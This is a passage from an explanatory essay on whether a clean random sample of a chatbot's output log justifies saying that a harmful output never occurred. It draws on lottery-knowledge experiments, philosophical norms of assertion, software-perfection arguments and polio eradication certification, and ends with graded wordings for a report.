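| A ticket lost, or an animal is a zebra | 138 | 11% (ticket) | 78% (zebra at a zoo), 73% (zebra at a farm) |
| A dancing bear is real | 67 | 42% (considering the odds) | 74% (looking carefully) |
| A ticket lost a rigged lottery | 155 | 14% (odds of 1 in 10 million) | 35% (the mafia rigged it) |
| Soil lacks a certain property | 113 | 27% (regional figures) | 48% (a test of this soil) |
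| A plant contains a chemical | 126 | 49% (a book on such plants) | 68% (a test of this plant) |
| A beret contains certain fibres | 124 | 42% (research on such berets) | 61% (a test of this beret) |
| A bowl is Minoan | 115 | 52% (99% of similar bowls are) | 46% (99% likely for this bowl) |

In the last four stories, the other evidence was also only probable, but it concerned the particular item. Friedman and Turri call this an inside view, and call reasoning from a wider group an outside view. In three of the four stories, people were more willing to say that someone knew something when the evidence gave an inside view. The exception was the story about the bowl, perhaps because it didn't say how experts had reached their conclusion.

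Some of these comparisons are less well controlled than others. The story about the first ticket leaves out the odds, so participants had to guess why the character thought it had lost. As printed, the soil story places the land in Springville but gives regional figures for Springfield. If participants saw that wording, some may have denied knowledge because the figures described the wrong town.

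Most participants thought that beliefs based on odds were justified, including 83 percent in the first lottery story. They shared philosophers' usual view about knowledge but disagreed with Nelkin and Smith, who hold that the odds don't justify believing that a ticket lost.

Ebert and colleagues found the same split in two online surveys with 269 and 168 valid participants. Across the lotteries in the second survey, participants judged that the ticket holder was justified in believing that the ticket had lost in 90 percent of answers, but that the holder knew it in only 19 percent. The figure for knowledge hardly changed with the size of the lottery, from 14 percent when the chance of winning was 1 in 10,000 to 17 percent when it was 1 in 10^80, while the figure for justified belief rose from 82 to 97 percent.

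They also tested Sutton's suggestion that people approve of believing that the ticket lost only because they confuse this with believing that it probably lost. Some participants first answered a question about a belief that the ticket was "very likely" to have lost, which should have drawn their attention to the difference. These participants still judged the belief that the ticket lost to be justified in 88 percent of their answers, compared with 90 percent for participants who had not seen that question, so the surveys don't support Sutton's explanation.

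### Changing the wording

In *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, Turri (2016) reports an experiment in which wording alone changed the usual result. The 209 participants read about Janice, who wants to know either whether her lottery ticket is a loser or whether her beret contains certain fibres. In the outside version of the lottery story, she learns that 99 percent of all tickets lose. In the inside version, a statistical analysis of her ticket's numbers shows that they are 99 percent likely to lose. Participants rated how much they agreed that she knows, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral.

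| Story | Outside version | Inside version |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 3.24 | 4.62 |
| Beret | 4.75 | 5.55 |

For the ticket, the average response moved from mild disagreement to mild agreement, although both groups put its chance of losing at about 98 percent. But in an ordinary lottery, analysing a ticket's numbers gives no information beyond the general odds. Unless participants imagined an unfair draw, they were responding to a description that made the evidence sound specific. This weakens the case for treating such intuitions as a guide to what can be known.

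Turri also describes an experiment he ran with Ori Friedman and Ashley Keefner that links knowledge to verdicts. Participants read about a taxi that destroys a prize-winning rose garden and a computer that analyses video of the scene. Some read that 80 percent of the taxis on the road were Blue Cabs, and others read that the taxi was 80 percent likely to be a Blue Cab. Both groups gave about the same probability that a Blue Cab was responsible, but the second group was more willing to say that the jurors knew this and should rule against the company.

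Whether people say that someone knows something depends on the subject as well as the wording. Earlier experiments by Turri and Friedman used a banknote with a ten-digit serial number. When a character concluded that the serial number was not the winning lottery number, 50 percent of participants said she knew this. When she concluded that it was not Barack Obama's phone number, 63 percent did, though that difference was only marginal. In ordinary lottery stories the figure was about 20 percent. Turri suggests that people have a stock response to lotteries, "You never know", which they apply less readily elsewhere.

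In Turri's experiment, the acknowledged chance of error can't explain why some people denied that Janice knew, because 96 percent of those who agreed that she knew also gave some chance that she was wrong. Knowledge ratings correlated closely with agreement that the belief was true and that Janice should state it. In the outside version, agreement that it was "true" the ticket was a loser averaged only 3.58, despite the 98 percent probability. Some people may therefore deny that Janice knows because they hesitate to call her belief true.

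### Which reasons apply to a log?

A verdict concerns a particular person or company, who may lose money or freedom because of it. "No hit occurred" is a claim about a total, and accepting it doesn't involve blaming anyone. Buchak's argument therefore doesn't apply to it, and neither does the objection that an honest spectator may have to pay twice.

The court decisions more favourable to statistical evidence mostly support claims about rates. The workers at Tyson used a sample to estimate average times, and the samples in the court orders about chatbot logs were also meant for estimating how often something happened. The organisers of the rodeo know that 501 people didn't pay, and they get into difficulty only when they accuse a particular person. The analyst doesn't know how many times the rare output occurred, and saying flatly that it never did means claiming that each of the 99 million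 unread outputs is clean.

Under Thomson's causal requirement, the analyst has the right kind of evidence that hits are rare, but not that none occurred. The rarity of hits helps explain why the sample is clean, so the sample has a causal link to the rate. Thomson gives the example of a driver who can tell only that the vehicle coming towards her is a taxi. The fact that it is a taxi explains what she saw, but the fact that it is red does not. Similarly, whether the unread outputs contain one hit or none does not help explain the clean sample.

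The argument from incentives also has some force. Suppose a company may advertise that its chatbot never gives poison instructions if a random 1 percent of the log is clean. If the full log contained ten poison answers, the company would pass 90 percent of the time. Eliminating all ten would only raise that chance from 90 to 100 percent, so the company would have little reason to spend much on it. A test that rewarded finding and fixing the cause of poison answers would give the company more reason to do so.

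The experiments are harder to apply, because they were about one ticket, one bus or one plant, not a long series of events. They suggest that readers may react to how a report describes its evidence. "Our analysis shows that this log is 99 percent likely to be clean" sounds like inside information, while "99 percent of logs like this one are clean" sounds like outside information. If people respond as they did to Janice's ticket, they will be more willing to say the analyst knows the log is clean after reading the first sentence than after reading the second. But a clean sample cannot give the 99 percent figure without a prior, and that prior might itself come from figures about other logs.

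## When may one say flatly that it never occurred?

The wording of a report may affect whether readers think the analyst knows a claim is true, but it doesn't settle whether the analyst is entitled to make that claim. Philosophers have often used lottery tickets to study when someone is entitled to assert something, that is, to state it as fact without hedging.

Suppose someone holds one of 20 million lottery tickets, only one of which won. DeRose observes that the holder can properly say that the ticket probably lost, that this is all but certain, or even that it is quite certain. But it seems wrong to say simply "It's a loser". That sentence seems to need better support than the ones that mention certainty, even though it doesn't mention certainty itself.

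### Asserting only what one knows

DeRose's working hypothesis is that people can't properly say "It's a loser" because they don't know it. Peter Unger argued in 1975 that people present themselves as knowing what they assert, and Timothy Williamson later defended a corresponding rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* states the rule as "assert that p only if one knows that p". On this view, someone who asserts something without knowing it lacks the authority to assert it, like someone who gives an order without the authority to command.

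Ordinary conversation offers some support for the view that one should say flatly only what one knows. People ask "How do you know?" even when the speaker never claimed to know. "No hit occurred, but I don't know whether one did" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. When a challenged speaker replies "I think so" or "probably", listeners normally take this as a retreat to a weaker claim.

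The lottery is the main support for Williamson's rule because it seems to rule out simpler rules. If people only had to say what is true, the holder of a losing ticket would do nothing wrong by saying that it lost. If they only had to say what is very probable, a large enough lottery would make the statement acceptable, and it doesn't seem to. Williamson's rule easily explains why the statement seems wrong, but only if the holder doesn't know that the ticket lost. Engel thinks the holder can know this, as do Hill and Schechter.

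Under this rule, an analyst who has read the million outputs carefully may say that the sample contains no hits, and probably also that fewer than 1 output in 100,000 is a hit. Whether the analyst may say that the log contains no hits depends partly on whether statistical evidence can give knowledge and partly on luck. An analyst who says this when the log contains an unread hit has certainly broken the rule, while another with the same evidence and a clean log may not have. Defenders of the rule can reply that people sometimes break rules blamelessly, as a driver with a faulty speedometer may break the speed limit.

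### Is reasonable belief enough?

In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) rejects Williamson's rule because speakers sometimes deserve no criticism for asserting things they don't know. In one of her cases, a teacher whose faith keeps her from believing in evolution tells her class that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, but she seems to have done her job properly. Lackey requires only that it be reasonable for speakers to believe what they assert. Igor Douven proposes a similar rule, that one should assert only what is rationally credible. On either view, the two analysts are equally entitled to their claims.

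An account of these rules also has to explain what is wrong with saying "It's a loser" about a lottery ticket. Douven answers that the odds don't make it rational to believe the ticket lost, since otherwise the lottery paradox would follow. But this answer requires a way to exclude lottery propositions, and no purely formal rule provides one. Douven's answer also conflicts with popular opinion, since most participants in the surveys by Ebert and colleagues judged the belief justified.

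Someone who agrees with those participants can say that the flat statement is merely misleading, because it suggests that the speaker has heard the result. If that were the only problem, the analyst could avoid it by writing, "We read a random 1 percent of the log and found no hit, so none occurred," since nobody would think the analyst had read the rest. But that sentence still seems wrong, because the conclusion doesn't follow.

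### Weak belief and strong assertion

In *Belief is weak* (2016), Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue that believing something only requires thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. A ticket holder may therefore believe that the ticket lost without being entitled to say so. Their grammatical evidence includes the fact that "I don't believe it occurred" usually means that the speaker believes it did not occur, whereas "I'm not certain it occurred" doesn't mean that the speaker is certain it did not. Roger Clarke replies in *Strong belief is ordinary* that several other English expressions for belief do not behave this way, so the ordinary concept of belief may be stronger than the words "believe" and "think" suggest.

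If Hawthorne and his colleagues are right about the word "believe", a company that writes "We believe our chatbot never gave poison instructions" tells its readers only that it thinks this is likely. Saying flatly that the chatbot never did would take nearly complete confidence, and even that may not be enough. In DeRose's example, someone who is 99.999995 percent sure that a ticket lost still seems unable to say outright that it lost.

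Suppose the analyst has good statistical evidence that the log is 99.9 percent likely to be clean. All these philosophers would let the analyst say that it is very probably clean. Williamson's rule allows the analyst to say flatly that it is clean only if statistical evidence can give knowledge, and Lackey's and Douven's rules allow this only if such evidence can make the belief reasonable. For Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, it depends on whether 99.9 percent is close enough to complete confidence. But an analyst with only the clean sample and no defensible prior can't even say that the log is probably clean, so none of these views would permit the flat claim.

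### Searching the whole log

To say flatly that the output never occurred, the analyst needs evidence that can distinguish one hit from none. A random 1 percent sample would miss a single hit 99 percent of the time, while a search of the whole log with a 99 percent detection rate would miss it only 1 percent of the time. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking the log is equally likely to contain no hits or exactly one. Finding no hits in the sample raises the probability that the log has none from 50 to 50.3 percent, while finding none in the full search raises it to 99 percent.

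Adding a second search tool may help less than it seems. If two tools each miss 10 percent of hits, the share that escapes both is 1 percent only if the tools miss hits independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that experiments with differently designed versions of the same software have shown that one can't assume they fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

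Suppose that 90 percent of poison instructions name the poison, and each of two tools finds 99 percent of those. The other 10 percent use only chemical formulas, and each tool finds 10 percent of those. Each tool then finds about 90 percent of the instructions overall, but both miss the same 8 percent or so. Planting known examples in the log won't reveal the problem unless somebody thinks to include some that use only formulas.

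### Blocking mechanisms and proofs

A filter that removes poison instructions can support the claim that none occurred in outputs nobody has read, but only for the period when the company used it. The claim also depends on where the company records outputs, because a log made before filtering may include poison instructions that no user received.

A mechanism may detect a problem but fail to prevent it because another part of the system discards the warning. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped. The tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used whichever one it rated healthier. That computer issued the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels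 and could raise an alarm, but the plane's warning computer discarded that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which had affected the requirements for several components. Checking each component against its requirements might therefore not have revealed the problem.

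A mathematical proof has a similar weakness. It can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but the specification may be wrong. Engineers might prove that a filter deletes every text containing any of 500 names of poisons. Instructions that used only chemical formulas would still get through, even though the proof was valid. The company might also have run a different version of the filter from the one the engineers checked. The analyst could avoid the problem with formulas by defining a hit as any text containing one of the 500 names, but then finding no hits would not show that there were no poison instructions.

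### Software that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby suggest expressing the doubt that remains after a proof as a probability that the software is imperfect. They call software "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure. They avoid "correct" because people usually judge correctness against detailed requirements, which may be mistaken. Assessors can't be certain that a program is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it is from evidence such as a simple design, a formal specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without any failures. They consider probabilities of imperfection from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible.

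The idea came from work on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, so it was allowed at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might reasonably claim that its design had no faults.

Suppose the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The chance that both fail on a particular demand is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on how difficult a particular demand is. Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that could affect both systems, such as misunderstood safety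 requirements.

Aviation rules show why even a tiny failure rate may not support a claim of "never". They require catastrophic failures to be so improbable that nobody expects one in the combined service life of all aircraft of the same type. In practice, this allows at most one failure of each kind per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain the figure with a fleet that flies about 10 million hours in total and has 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure. At the maximum rate, each kind has a 1 percent chance of ever happening in that fleet. But if all 100 kinds had that rate and were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 percent.

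Risk does not accumulate in this way when a filter may be perfect. Suppose a chatbot produces hits at a rate of 1 in a million before filtering. One filter misses a random 1 percent of them. Another has a 99 percent chance of catching every hit and a 1 percent chance of catching none. On average, each filter lets through one hit per 100 million outputs, but they have very different chances of producing a log with no hits.

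| Outputs in the log | Clean log if the filter misses 1% of hits | Clean log if the filter is 99% likely to be perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% | 99% |
| 100 million | 37% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 0.005% | 99% |

Evidence about the filter's design can therefore justify some prior probability that the rate is exactly zero, which the sample alone could not. If the filter were useless, a million outputs would all be clean about 37 percent of the time, so a clean sample then raises the probability that the filter is perfect from 99 to 99.6 percent. Littlewood and Rushby cite related work showing that a growing record without failures should shift belief towards perfection. But a filter that missed only one very rare kind of hit would usually give a clean sample too, so the sample can't do much to rule out such a flaw.

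The starting probability is also hard to choose. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the records of earlier, similar systems. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, weaken the requirement from perfect to "quasi-perfect". A weaker standard like this may suit language models better, because the rate of a given output is rarely exactly zero but may be low enough that the output never appears in a log.

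### How long without a case of polio?

Health officials face a similar problem when deciding whether they have eradicated polio. WHO (1995) defined the goal as eradicating all wild polioviruses, so finding no paralysed children isn't enough to show success. Only about 1 in 200 infections with type 1, the only wild type still circulating, causes paralysis. Even if doctors reported every case of paralysis, 200 infections would have about a 37 percent chance of leading to no reports.

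Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, used computer simulations to estimate how long a population must go without cases before one can be confident that the virus has gone. Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, explain that researchers run a simulation many times, count the periods of a given length without a detected case, and calculate the share of those periods in which the virus was still spreading. For a population of 200,000, Eichner and Dietz found that the chance of silent infection could be as high as 38 percent after two years without a case. Reaching 95 percent certainty that the virus had gone took more than three years. After five years, the chance of silent infection was between 0.1 and 1 percent.

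Time without a case is good evidence here because a virus must keep infecting people to survive. If it persists, it will probably cause a detectable case eventually, and once infections stop, it can return only from elsewhere. In the model by Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, completely isolated populations of 4,000 or fewer could not sustain the virus for more than five years. A chatbot's hits don't depend on earlier hits in this way, so they can be extremely rare and still continue indefinitely.

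The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio Certification* requires every country in a region to go at least three years without wild virus, with adequate surveillance, before the region can be certified. Surveillance matters because Eichner and Dietz assumed that doctors would report every paralytic case, as *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) points out. Officials check surveillance partly by counting reports of children with sudden paralysis from other causes. In countries where polio is endemic, the target is at least 2 reports per 100,000 children under 15. A place that reports far fewer is probably missing polio cases as well. This check is like testing a log search with planted hits, except that these cases occur naturally.

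Surveillance can fail, as it did in Nigeria. The country reported no wild polio for two years after July 2014, and the WHO took it off the list of endemic countries. According to Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, one statistical study had estimated a 93 percent chance that Africa would be free of wild polio if no new cases appeared by the end of 2015. In the summer of 2016, four children in the state of Borno developed polio.

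Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of the children's viruses dated from 2013, so the virus had been spreading undetected for years. Insurgency had kept effective vaccination and surveillance from reaching about half of the state's settlements. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* adds that many people in the programme had thought the populations there too small and dispersed to sustain the virus. One failure doesn't refute an estimate of 93 percent, but the unobserved people differed from the others in a crucial way, because vaccinators couldn't reach them either.

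Nightingale and colleagues later tested whether a more detailed model would have given a better warning. For each month and each of Nigeria's 774 local areas, they estimated the chance of detecting an infection by multiplying the probabilities that an infected person becomes paralysed, that someone reports it, that health workers collect a usable stool sample, and that the laboratory finds the virus. They made a similar calculation for sewage samples. After 23 months without a detection, the model gave an 85 percent probability that Nigeria was free of the virus, which was still circulating. By August 2020, when officials certified its elimination, the probability was 98 percent.

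Nightingale and colleagues consider both results consistent with what happened, but two periods in one country are a limited test. Their model defines "free" as having infections below a chosen level, and they acknowledge there is no firm evidence about what level would sustain transmission. The model therefore estimates the probability that the infection rate is low. A low rate implies eventual absence only if the virus can't persist at that rate.

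The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* (2022) reports that the commission responsible for global certification no longer thought a fixed three-year period was necessarily justified. Sewage sampling and genetic analysis might give confidence sooner, and the commission recommended judging each area by its own circumstances. Three years may be too short in some places. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues found that reaching 95 percent confidence could take almost six years if an undervaccinated group was completely isolated and surveillance detected only a tenth of its cases.

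After a meeting in November 2025, the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication proposed guidance to help certified regions show that they were free of wild type 1 virus and "would have detected" it if it had circulated. This resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition on knowledge. According to the commission's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026), global certification could not happen before 2029. Pakistan still uses the three-year benchmark. Abbasi's *Pakistan eyes polio-free status by 2029-30* (2026) reports that transmission there must stop by early 2027 to meet it. That may be difficult, since Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in neighbouring Afghanistan by late October, twice the total for 2025.

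### Four ways to word the report

The analyst could report the result in four ways, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "None of the 1 million outputs in our sample gives poison instructions." | A careful reading of every output in the sample, with almost no chance of missing a hit |
| "At most about 300 of the 100 million outputs give poison instructions (95 percent upper bound)." | A random sample from the complete log, with an adjustment for the detection rate |
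| "The log probably contains no poison instructions." | A clean sample and a defensible prior, based for example on tests of the filter |
| "The log contains no poison instructions." | A complete log, and either a search of all of it that would be very unlikely to miss a hit or a blocking mechanism that was always in use and is almost certainly perfect |

If the program that searched the sample might have missed the output, the analyst should write "we found none" instead of claiming that the sample contains none. Kaur's table of sample sizes can help with claims about the rate, but no sample size in it justifies either of the last two wordings. An analyst who writes "probably" should also explain the prior, because readers with different prior beliefs may reach a different conclusion from the same sample.

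Suppose tests of the filter make the analyst 90 percent sure that the log is clean, and the only alternative is a single hit. The analyst then searches the whole log with a 99 percent detection rate and finds nothing. The probability of a clean log rises to 99.9 percent.

The analyst now has a much better case for saying flatly that the output never occurred, because that could be false only if both the filter and the search had failed. If such failures would need a special explanation, the analyst may also have the normic support that Smith requires. But if both tools sometimes miss the output at random, the analyst is relying on the odds, like the ticket holder, and should write that it "very probably" never occurred.
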